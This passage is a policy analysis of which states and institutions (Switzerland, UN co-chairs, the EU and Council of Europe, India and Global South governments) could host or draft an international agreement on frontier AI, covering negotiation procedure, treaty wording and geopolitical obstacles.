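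Singapore has also backed binding oversight, which the Trump administration opposes, by signing the September leaders' call and suggesting a framework convention. If Kydd is right, wanting an agreement that much would make its warnings less believable. It could reduce this problem by passing on exact wording and test results, which the recipient can judge without trusting Singapore.

Chairing ASEAN gives Singapore a chance to try to act as a go-between. The chair hosts the East Asia Summit, which includes both the United States and China and usually meets in October or November. In 2027 that would be shortly before, or at about the same time as, the G20 summit where Burnham wants leaders to agree his compact.

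## Switzerland and other small states as hosts and chairs

When governments want a host or chair, they often pass over well-connected states such as Singapore for one that has taken neither side. Switzerland is the usual suggestion. People call such states neutral, but the word has at least three meanings, and a state can be neutral in one sense but not the others.

### Three meanings of "neutral"

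Switzerland has been permanently neutral since 1815, but a negotiator can infer very little from that about how a Swiss chair would handle a limit on AI training runs. In law, neutrality means staying out of other countries' wars. Under the Hague Conventions of 1907, a neutral state may not supply either side with troops or weapons, or let either side move forces across its territory.

Switzerland has a stake in the AI industry, so it is not neutral in that respect. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have opened research offices in Zurich. The government offered to host an AI summit partly to strengthen the country's position as a research and innovation hub, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025).

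The third meaning is even-handed chairing, which includes reporting every delegation's views accurately and keeping the chair's own preferences out of compromise texts. A state can do this without being neutral in either of the other senses. Estonia belongs to NATO, yet its ambassador co-chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026. Costa Rica abolished its army in 1948, declared itself permanently neutral in 1983 and has no frontier developer. But a Chinese delegation might doubt a Costa Rican chair, because in 2023 the country adopted rules that effectively kept Huawei out of its 5G networks.

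A host's or chair's conduct probably matters most for a treaty's wording, and delegations can judge it as the talks proceed. Its stake in the AI industry matters mainly for clauses on chips and training. Legal neutrality is the least relevant of the three, though most people who suggest Switzerland have it in mind.

### What a host controls

A host's power depends on who called the meeting. The UN Global Dialogue met at Palexpo, a Geneva exhibition centre where Switzerland will hold its own AI summit in 2027. The UN General Assembly chose the city and year for the Dialogue in a resolution, and the two co-chairs, from Estonia and El Salvador, issued the invitation letter, according to Digital Watch's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva*. Switzerland did little more than provide the venue. For its own summit, it has the same convening power that Britain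 and France had for theirs.

A host also decides who may enter the country. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the UN General Assembly moved its debate on Palestine from New York to Geneva to hear him. AI talks in the United States could run into the same problem if China wanted to send an engineer from a company under American sanctions.

No host can make governments attend or sign. In June 2024 Switzerland held a peace conference on Ukraine without inviting Russia. China stayed away, and India and Saudi Arabia attended but did not endorse the final statement.

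### What Geneva offers

About 180 states have missions in Geneva, so even small countries can follow long negotiations there without flying anyone in. Diplomats in the city negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention and much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Geneva also hosts UN human-rights committees and the talks on autonomous weapons.

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, and a year later US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent agreed a tariff truce with Chinese negotiators there. Both governments clearly find the city acceptable as a venue. This is weak evidence that they would accept a Swiss draft, because Switzerland only hosted the talks.

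### The 2027 summit

The Geneva AI Summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Its theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN for a decade, will coordinate the preparations as the government's delegate. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs and promises that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or political outcomes.

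Switzerland has not announced a negotiated text for the 2027 AI summit in Geneva. In February, President Guy Parmelin said the summit would focus on international law and building commonly accepted rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The aims the government published in August are vaguer. They refer to "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" but not to international law, a declaration or a treaty. All the earlier summits produced some kind of statement, so a declaration could still follow.

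If the Geneva summit produces a text, the United States might sign it. It refused to sign in Paris but signed in New Delhi, even though Kratsios repeated his rejection of global AI governance there, as Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026) reported. The United States seems willing to sign a summit text that requires little of it, so its signature in Geneva would not be very informative.

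Switzerland's best asset for drafting may be Thomas Schneider, an ambassador and vice-director of its communications office, who led the negotiations among 55 countries on the Council of Europe's AI convention. Very few people have taken a treaty on AI from first draft to final text. But Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, said of the summit that "we will only be the facilitators", and he doubts that any single instrument can govern AI. He compares AI to engines, which countries regulate through thousands of separate rules for cars, aircraft, factories and drivers.

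The comparison between AI and engines works well for everyday uses of AI, and it would suit a drafter who wanted to start small, for example with incident notification. It is less convincing for the most capable models, because governments had two centuries to adapt their rules to engines and no single engine could cause a global disaster.

### Doubts about Switzerland

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions. The law of neutrality allows this, but Russia declared that Switzerland was no longer neutral and refused to let it represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow. China still sent officials to Geneva for the AI talks two years later, so the city is still usable as a venue despite the sanctions. But Chinese officials could conclude that Switzerland would join Western sanctions in a crisis over Taiwan, which would count against a Swiss chair in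 talks about chips.

Switzerland is also exposed to American pressure. In August 2025 the United States put a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, then agreed in November to cut it to 15% after Swiss companies promised to invest $200 billion in America. Earlier that year the outgoing Biden administration had left Switzerland off a list of 18 partners with nearly unrestricted access to advanced AI chips. The Trump administration scrapped the rule before it took effect, but the Swiss had learned that Washington could restrict their supply. A Swiss chair would have reason to consider both episodes before issuing a text that Trump disliked.

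The most direct problem for a Swiss chair is that Switzerland also speaks for a group of states. In 2026 it chairs the Freedom Online Coalition, which promotes human rights on the internet and does not include China. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about forty states at the Global Dialogue in July and warned of arbitrary surveillance and disinformation. Chinese diplomats could easily think the surveillance remark was aimed at them. The chairmanship lasts only one year, so this problem should be smaller by the time of the summit.

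UN agencies in Geneva have cut thousands of jobs since 2025, as the United States and other donors reduced their contributions. Switzerland has approved 269 million francs to stabilise the city's international organisations, according to Digital Watch's *Welcome address*. It can pay for buildings and conferences fairly easily, but it is harder to replace the experienced lawyers and secretariat staff that treaty talks depend on.

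### Spain and Costa Rica

The UN often puts two ambassadors in charge of a negotiation, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly chose Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain and Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica to lead talks on the terms for a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue (Spanish Foreign Ministry, *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations*, 2025). Spain has nearly 50 million people, so it is not a small state, but it has no frontier AI developer.

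The two ambassadors wrote the first draft and revised it after each round of comments, which gave them real power over the wording. But they could not keep all of their plan for what would follow the panel and the Dialogue. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes how it shrank.

| Version (2025) | What governments would produce by the 2027 review of UN digital policy |
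|---|---|
| Third revision, 24 June | A General Assembly resolution on AI governance |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | A declaration, reached through negotiations |
| Adopted text, 26 August | "Common understandings", reached through consultations |

The co-facilitators also controlled the timing. Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated the fourth revision on 17 July under a silence procedure, under which governments would accept the text unless one of them objected by 1 p.m. the next day. This puts pressure on a delegation with minor complaints, which must openly hold up the text or give way. A fifth revision followed, dated 1 August, so at least one delegation presumably objected.

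States read every revision because even a small change can affect who gets seats. The third revision of the draft resolution let no more than two people of any one nationality sit on the 40-member Scientific Panel on AI. The fourth replaced that limit with a cap on the number from any one employer or institution, according to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Countries with many AI researchers could then have taken far more seats. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), has both limits.

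The co-facilitators found wording that no state would block, and the Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States later voted against appointing the panel's members, and lost by 117 votes to 2. An American diplomat quoted in Newsday called the panel "a significant overreach".

### The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue

The resolution let Rein Tammsaar of Estonia and Egriselda López of El Salvador pick the main topics in 2026 and write a summary in their own name. They grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four clusters, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue. Because no government had to approve the summary, they had a lot of freedom over its wording, but it was also easy to ignore.

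The summary lists four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights (especially those of children) and the need for cooperation. One cluster at the meeting was about safe and secure AI, but none of the four areas covers testing or limiting models. The co-chairs may have heard no agreement on these subjects, or they may have avoided them to keep every government's support. Either way, the summary offers little to someone drafting a treaty on frontier AI.

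Before the meeting, Tammsaar had hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", IT-Online reported, a reference to the city where 50 states signed the UN Charter in 1945. A non-binding summary was unlikely to achieve that.

The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that, at a meeting straight after the Dialogue, participants from civil society, universities and companies wanted organisers to be more open about how they shape the agenda.

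On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to chair the second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also hold consultations among governments to reach the "common understandings" in time for the UN review in September 2027. They will need to settle wording with up to 193 governments, although the UN says that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum".

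Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea bring very different things to the role of chair. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and no AI industry to protect, but it has long recognised Taiwan instead of Beijing, which could make private conversations with Chinese diplomats awkward. South Korea is an American ally, a member of Pax Silica and the home of two of the largest makers of memory chips for AI. It also has the most relevant drafting experience of any country that has co-chaired the Dialogue. It has sponsored a UN resolution on military AI with the Netherlands for three years in a row, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026).

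### Who supplies the expertise

Chan Valverde was Costa Rica's lead negotiator on the Arms Trade Treaty from 2010 to 2015, according to the United Nations' *Ambassador Maritza Chan*. That experience prepared her well for a resolution about seats, dates and reports, but a chair of talks on frontier AI would face edits that are much harder to judge.

Suppose a draft treaty covers any model that a developer trains with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a delegation asks to add the words "in a single training run". A developer could then train a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, stop, and start a second run of the same size from where the first ended. The treaty would not cover this model, even though its training used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in total. A chair who did not understand the edit might accept it as a clarification and lose control over which models the clause covers.

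A chair can get help from several places, each with drawbacks. In *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), New York University's Center on International Cooperation recommends that the new co-chairs use the UN Scientific Panel as a guide. The Panel could explain how developers split training runs, but its reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it could hardly tell the chair which number to choose.

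UN staff are another source of help, and Chan (2025) advised anyone leading a UN negotiation to seek it from the start. The Dialogue's secretariat comes from the UN's telecommunications and cultural agencies and two offices close to the Secretary-General, none of which tests frontier models. Companies know far more about these models. Gómez Hernández said in Envoy's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?* that the leading figures in each field would have to identify the weaknesses themselves. But the companies that best understand a loophole in a training limit may also stand to gain from it.

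A group of experts whom governments appoint to draft the agreement looks more suitable. Chan gives an example from 2024, when states agreed to set up a technical group on small arms because 3D printing and plastic parts were making guns harder to control. Members of such a group would answer to governments, so they might bring national positions, but experts from rival states would also have a reason to expose each other's loopholes.

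Early technical work by experts helped the negotiations on the nuclear test ban. In 1976 the disarmament committee in Geneva set up a group of seismologists and other experts from many countries. Over the next twenty years they worked out how to detect secret explosions and ran three large international trials. When the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker chaired the final talks in 1996, he could put forward a chair's text without being a seismologist, because the experts had already done much of the work on monitoring. India blocked the text in Geneva, so Australia took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty is still not in force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. An AI negotiation is unlikely to have twenty years for its technical work, which is a strong reason to start that work before states agree on a mandate.

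## The European Union and the Council of Europe as sources of treaty text

Drafters of an AI agreement will probably borrow wording that some governments already apply, because delegations find it easier to accept. Europe has two sources of such wording. The European Union (EU), whose laws bind its 27 member states, passed the AI Act in 2024. The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 states founded in 1949 to protect human rights, adopted the first binding treaty on AI that year. Every EU member also belongs to the Council of Europe, as do Britain, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine.

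EU law spreads beyond Europe through companies, which must obey it to sell to European customers and often find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A Council of Europe treaty spreads when governments outside Europe join it. The 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, for example, has about 80 parties, including the United States and Japan.

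### Rules that follow the market

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026) notes that the AI Act applies to companies that place AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. Bradford's argument works best for products that are expensive to make in several versions, such as frontier models. Developers don't want to repeat a huge training run for Europe alone, so tests done to satisfy the EU can also protect people elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models in 2025, but Meta refused.

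But a company can sell different products in different places. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. The Act applies mainly once a developer puts a model on the market, so a model that a company uses only for its own research can largely fall outside it. That is a serious gap for anyone worried about AI systems that build better AI systems. And a company's compliance with the Act does not bind its government, whose military may be the user that other states fear most.

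The AI Act has also run late. In May 2023 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, asked two standards bodies to write the technical standards for high-risk AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard appeared only in October 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depend on these standards. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules were due to apply. Stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must comply by December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026), and AI inside regulated products by August 2028.

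Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the AI Act was too demanding to begin with and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and gave the EU more time. The amendments also made the law stricter in places. They banned AI that produces non-consensual sexual images, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says they gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement. The duties on general-purpose models, which are the ones a frontier treaty would draw on, have applied since August 2025. Still, foreign governments considering copying the Act have seen the EU postpone large parts of it. The reason for the delay also matters to treaty drafters, because a clause that relies on unwritten standards can't take effect until someone writes them.

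Some of the EU's wording is worth borrowing even if the Brussels effect is weak. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and it lets the Commission change that number without a new law. The Code of Practice gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying itself out of its developer's control. These categories would be a reasonable starting point for American and Chinese officials who need to define an AI incident, although they would probably not want to cite the EU as the source.

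### Who wrote the Framework Convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a treaty meant to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In June 2022 the organisation's member governments told a new Committee on AI to write it. The chair supplied the first draft, and the talks finished in March 2024.

In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructed the negotiations from documents and seven interviews, mostly with participants. China, India and Russia were absent. The 46 member states could vote, while outside governments such as the United States, Canada and Japan took part as non-voting observers. In addition, 68 people from civil society, universities and companies could attend the plenary meetings. Even so, Hoxtell found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks.

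A smaller group that only governments could join drafted the text. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a news report that the United States had asked for this to keep countries' positions private. According to the report, governments never formally decided on the request, but the secretariat wrote it into the minutes as if they had. The report's anonymous sources said the secretariat was under American pressure and wanted an American signature. Officials told Hoxtell that they closed the group to save time and stop leaks, and both accounts could be true.

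The Commission had favoured open drafting. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022), a draft of the Commission's instructions, put openness first among the aims. The Commission gave way after some EU governments sided with the US and the UK.

### Companies and national security

The hardest dispute was over private companies. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover them unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted it to cover them only if a state opted in. Congress was still undecided on AI rules, so American negotiators could promise little beyond what the president could order federal agencies and their contractors to do. In January 2024 the talks stalled, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty covered companies, according to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI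 Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

The Americans largely won. Under Article 3, in the text published by the Council of Europe, each party must apply the Convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other companies, it need only "address risks and impacts", and it declares how it will do so. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten* records two very different declarations:

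- Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures" and did not name any.
- The EU promised to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to companies by implementing the AI Act.

The EU made its declaration on 15 May 2026. Ten weeks later it postponed much of the AI Act, which temporarily reduced its commitment on companies without any change to the treaty. *Heavyweight Fight, Did the US or EU KO the AI Treaty?* (National Law Review, 2024) points out that a party can also change its declaration at any time.

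The two sides reversed positions on national security, which the United States wanted the treaty to cover, partly because China would then have to accept limits on its security services or stay out. The EU's member states consider national security their own responsibility and had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act. They gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it, so the United States eventually conceded.

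Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the result a "blanket exemption". The Convention does require exempt activities to respect international law, a phrase that campaigners fought for. It also excludes national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use. The treaty therefore does little to constrain companies that train frontier models or armies that use them.

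The Council of Europe's own parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the draft's separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole" and urged every member state to apply the treaty in full to companies.

### What the concessions bought

Albania signed the Convention on 15 June 2026, bringing the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). They include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Israel and the EU. The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch database, whose latest entries date from June, listed only the EU's.

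The EU signed on behalf of its 27 member states, none of which signed separately, so together they count as one ratification. It doesn't count towards the three required from Council of Europe members, because the EU itself is not a member. Those three have to come from the 15 member states outside the EU that have signed, such as Britain, Norway and Andorra. The treaty then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. If four more ratifications arrived in mid-December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027.

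The United States got the exemption it wanted for companies and signed the treaty, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely to ratify under President Trump. Even if the United States never joins, the concession probably also brought in Britain, Canada and Japan. The United States may still ratify later, as it took five years to ratify the Budapest Convention. The concession weakened the treaty only to a limited extent, because the clause on companies is optional and the EU can still apply the treaty to companies in full.

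In a treaty on frontier AI, an optional clause that let each party decide whether to apply the limits to its companies could leave most training unrestricted, because companies do most of it. If drafters had to make a concession to a reluctant power, they could instead offer a time-limited exemption, such as one that expires after three years or one open only to states that ratify by a certain date.

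Neither side would accept terms that went beyond its own law. The United States accepted rules for government contractors because it already had the power to impose them, and the EU rejected rules on national security because its own AI Act contained none. If frontier AI follows the same pattern, the United States will not accept a treaty limit on training until it has passed a similar limit at home, or at least given itself the power to impose one. One treaty is weak evidence for this pattern, but no other binding AI treaty exists.

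These were friendly governments, which is the most discouraging part for a drafter. Many like-minded states also joined the Budapest Convention, but China and Russia stayed out and backed a separate cybercrime treaty at the UN. Hoxtell concludes that a strong regional treaty can provoke a weaker global one.

### How the EU negotiates

The Commission must get a mandate from the Council of the EU, where ministers from the member states meet, before it can negotiate a treaty. After the talks, the Council must approve signature. For a treaty like the Framework Convention, the European Parliament must then consent before the Council can approve ratification. The process for the Framework Convention went as follows.

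| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Commission requests a mandate | 18 August 2022 |
| Council grants it | 21 November 2022 |
| Negotiators agree the text | March 2024 |
| EU signs | 5 September 2024 |
| Commission proposes ratification | June 2025 |
| Parliament consents, by 455 votes to 101 | 11 March 2026 |
| Council approves ratification | 21 April 2026 |
| EU ratifies | 15 May 2026 |

Ratification took 20 months from signature, even though the EU wanted the treaty and the AI Act already met its requirements. The procedure also delayed serious negotiation by about a year, which is a long time in AI. The committee first met in April 2022, but Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until they had their mandate, and serious negotiation began only in spring 2023.

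The mandate also makes the EU inflexible during talks. The 2022 draft instructions required the Commission to meet national officials before every session and report to them afterwards. Suppose that on the last night a chair offers to drop a reporting duty in return for stricter testing. An American negotiator can telephone the White House, but the Commission's negotiator has to ask 27 governments if the offer falls outside the Commission's instructions.

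Inflexibility can help in bargaining, though. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that negotiators gain strength when they can show that they are unable to concede. The Americans gave way on national security because they accepted that the EU could not change its position. But inflexibility works best for blocking a clause and is less useful for writing one that others will accept.

In talks on a frontier AI treaty, the Commission would negotiate on model testing, where the EU has common rules. Member states are responsible for military and intelligence projects, so a halt that covered them would normally need ratification by all 27 as well as by the EU. The Framework Convention avoided this requirement by leaving out national security. National ratification can take years. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016, still needed approval from several national parliaments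 nine years later.

The EU moves much faster when a text is not binding. On 3 June 2026 its governments approved EU participation in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, without discussion, according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026). The Commission signed later that month. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) objects that the European Parliament never debated the decision. An interim declaration on frontier AI could probably be approved just as quickly, and would draw the same objection.

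### Access to Washington and Beijing

Joining Pax Silica brought the EU closer to Washington, on terms that show the EU's dependence on the United States. France had described the group as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, though it denies that it alone held up the decision. The Commission sought to reassure doubtful governments by saying that membership would not affect the EU's freedom to regulate. Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US* adds that the Commission would ask the United States to confirm access to advanced chips without export restrictions. Asking for chips puts the EU in a weak position to propose limits on them.

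The Trump administration also dislikes EU technology law. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had steered the AI Act, from entering the United States because of the EU's rules for online platforms. An American delegation would probably see an EU draft as an attempt to apply the AI Act through a treaty. It would probably be right, since the Commission's 2022 instructions required a treaty consistent with the Act.

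China has its own reasons for doubt. The EU has called it a "systemic rival" since 2019 and now belongs to a group set up largely to reduce dependence on it. The Council of Europe is even further from China, since its Convention is based on democracy and some American officials hoped to use it in their contest with Beijing. A state that did not help write the Convention can join only if every existing party agrees to invite it, so any one party could keep China out.

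Neither the EU nor the Council of Europe is likely to lead talks that include China, but China may still accept European wording. China's 2021 data protection law borrowed heavily from the EU's. Chinese officials seem willing to use a European text as long as nobody asks them to join a European institution.

The AI Office is the best answer to these doubts. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand a developer's documents, test a model itself, order it off the EU market and seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The British institute needs developers' permission to test unreleased models, whereas the AI Office has a legal right to examine any model sold in the EU. Hardly any other authority has such a right over both Chinese and American developers.

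This gives the EU more leverage over companies than over a treaty. A developer can keep its strongest model out of Europe, where the Office cannot inspect it. The United States could respond to a large fine with tariffs, which Trump threatened in August 2025 against countries whose digital rules he disliked. The Act also requires the Office to keep companies' secrets, so its staff could warn a treaty's drafters that a testing clause would not work, but often could not show them the results behind the warning.

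## India and other Global South states as leaders

Most people whom a global AI agreement would cover live in countries that did not help write the European texts and do not train frontier models. Many of these countries belong to the Global South, a loose name for the developing states of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They can claim to lead because a drafter from among them would represent people who must follow the rules but did not build the technology. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, told the UN in September that AI needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

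### Numbers, consent and shared interest

A coalition can most easily show that it is representative by counting its members. The G77, a coalition of developing countries founded in 1964, has more than 130 members and negotiates jointly at the UN. In the *Ministerial Declaration* (2026), its ministers claimed to represent two thirds of the world's nations, which would be enough to win most votes in the General Assembly if they all voted the same way.

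The G77 has its members' consent to speak for them, at least formally, because they agree on the statements its chair reads out. India speaks about the Global South without such consent, since no one appointed it to represent those countries.

A state that represents others also needs to share their interests. A developing country that hosts huge data centres may want a very different clause on computing power from one whose hospitals pay to use a chatbot.

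### The New Delhi summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the first of the AI summits held in the Global South. It drew more than 500,000 visitors, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). Attendees included Presidents Lula of Brazil and Macron of France, Yoshua Bengio, the White House's Michael Kratsios and many company chiefs. Nolan (2026) writes in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that some policymakers thought the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting.

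India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists endorsements from 90 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund. That is more than three times as many countries as signed at Bletchley, but South Africa, Nigeria and Pakistan are not on the list.

The declaration commits the governments that endorsed it to almost nothing. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley signatories had warned of catastrophic harm. The passage that comes closest to addressing safety, on "secure and trusted AI", recognises voluntary measures led by industry and notes that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

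Companies made two separate commitments, to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test models in more languages. Neither concerns dangerous capabilities. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Nolan that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors more urgently than ever, but none of this appeared in the official outcome.

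India had settled the wording of the AI Impact Summit declaration before delegates arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) reproduces a revised draft that EU governments received on 10 February, and the adopted text differs from it in little more than spelling and grammar. India can therefore produce a text that both the United States and China accept, though this one was easy to accept.

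It's unclear whether India left risk out of the declaration because it cared more about development or because the United States would otherwise have refused to sign. Both seem likely. But the declaration doesn't secure much access to AI either. It commits no money, chips or models, and the governments only "take note" of a voluntary charter on access.

### India as a candidate

India has very good access to AI companies. Anthropic counts India as its second-largest market, and OpenAI agreed to be the first customer of a data-centre business owned by the Indian company TCS. India's relations with the United States are less steady. In August 2025 the United States raised its tariff on Indian goods to 50%, partly because India was buying Russian oil, but six months later India joined the US-led Pax Silica on the sidelines of the summit.

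India would have a harder time winning over China than the United States. Soldiers from both countries died in a border clash in 2020, after which India banned TikTok and many other Chinese apps. India also stayed out of China's WAICO, which had 29 participating countries by July, including many of India's partners in the BRICS group of emerging economies. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that staying out could isolate India. India isn't a treaty ally of the United States, but Chinese officials would still have good reason to doubt an Indian chair's impartiality on chips.

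India has plenty of engineers but no frontier developer. Its AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, is a network of universities and research bodies, and it has no public record of testing unreleased models comparable to Britain's. India could contribute a good clause on testing models in many languages but would need outside help with one on training runs. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, concludes from the experience of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete self-reliance in AI is unrealistic for most nations.

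India has a claim to legitimacy because it has the world's largest population and has consistently asked for a wider group to write the rules. ANI's *India Calls for Human-Centric AI Governance at UN Dialogue* (2026) reports that its junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, told the Global Dialogue in July that the UN was the right platform for consensus. In September the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, urged developing countries to use their existing platforms to keep their concerns from being sidelined, according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’* (2026). But Pakistan, a G77 member with over 240 million people, would not want India to speak for it.

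India's views may be the biggest obstacle to it drafting a limit on AI. Jaishankar told the General Assembly that each nation has a right to shape its own AI ecosystem and develop its own models. India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let five states keep nuclear weapons and denied them to everyone else. Indian officials could see a cap on training runs as the same bargain if it left today's AI leaders ahead.

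### What the others have put forward

| State | Endorsed the New Delhi Declaration | Signed the September leaders' call at launch |
|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes |
| South Africa | No | Yes |

Of the last three, Brazil has the best credentials for drafting an agreement. It chaired BRICS in 2025, and at the Rio summit that July the leaders, including those of India and China, agreed a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). The projects are a practical way to share expertise, but they don't place any limits on AI.

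South Africa launched an AI for Africa initiative during its G20 presidency in 2025 to help the continent build computing capacity and skills. Its foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said in September that Africa must have a stake in shaping the rules, and linked this to the continent's critical minerals. South Africa's weakness is its poor access to Washington. After the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit, Trump said he would not invite South Africa to the next one.

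Kenya has mostly worked on texts jointly with others. When the General Assembly set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, G77 (2025) thanked Kenya's delegation for representing the group. In February 2026 Kenya hosted a meeting on AI diplomacy with Britain and South Korea, and it was a founding member of the network of AI safety institutes. It looks like a strong choice for co-chair, although it would need technical advisers.

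The G77's proposals go into the most detail about funding and the least about limits on AI. The *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), which Uruguay made for the Global Dialogue as the group's chair, proposes permanent support for AI skills and institutions, voluntary financing to pay for it, a Dialogue that arranges practical help, and better coordination within the UN. At a preparatory meeting in May, the G77 had gone further and said that voluntary approaches alone are "insufficient to address systemic risks", but it did not propose a threshold or a prohibition. It also objected to measures that restrict technology flows, which would include American export controls.

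### Would a Northern treaty fail in the South?

If the United States and its allies wrote a treaty on frontier risk and then opened it for signature, many Southern governments would object that nobody had consulted them. The G77 has said that an approach excluding most of the world's population is "neither sustainable nor acceptable". These governments could also suspect that limits on dangerous models would become a way to keep AI from them. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council in September that he took calls to slow frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

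Whether a treaty could work without Global South states depends on what it restricts. A limit on the largest training runs could begin without most of them, since so few have large data centres. But the limit might not last, because developers could move to countries outside the treaty. India alone expects over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. A ban on using AI to design pathogens would need wide membership from the start, since someone with a copied model could work almost anywhere.

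Governments in the Global South disagree about limits on AI. Kenya and South Africa signed a call for an institution that could verify standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, told the UN General Assembly, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina's president, Javier Milei, promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively.

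Many governments want both limits and access, but they usually rank access first. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that governments at the February meeting co-hosted by Kenya did not want to choose between innovation and safety. The G77 calls AI "first and foremost" a development issue, and in May it asked for an explicit development focus even in the discussions on safety. A treaty offering only limits would therefore struggle in the Global South, even though these states do not oppose limits in general.

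### Trading limits for access

A single agreement could in principle benefit both Southern governments and richer states. Southern governments would agree to inspect their data centres and turn away developers trying to escape the agreement's limits. In return, richer states would provide computing power, training and a reliable right to use advanced models.

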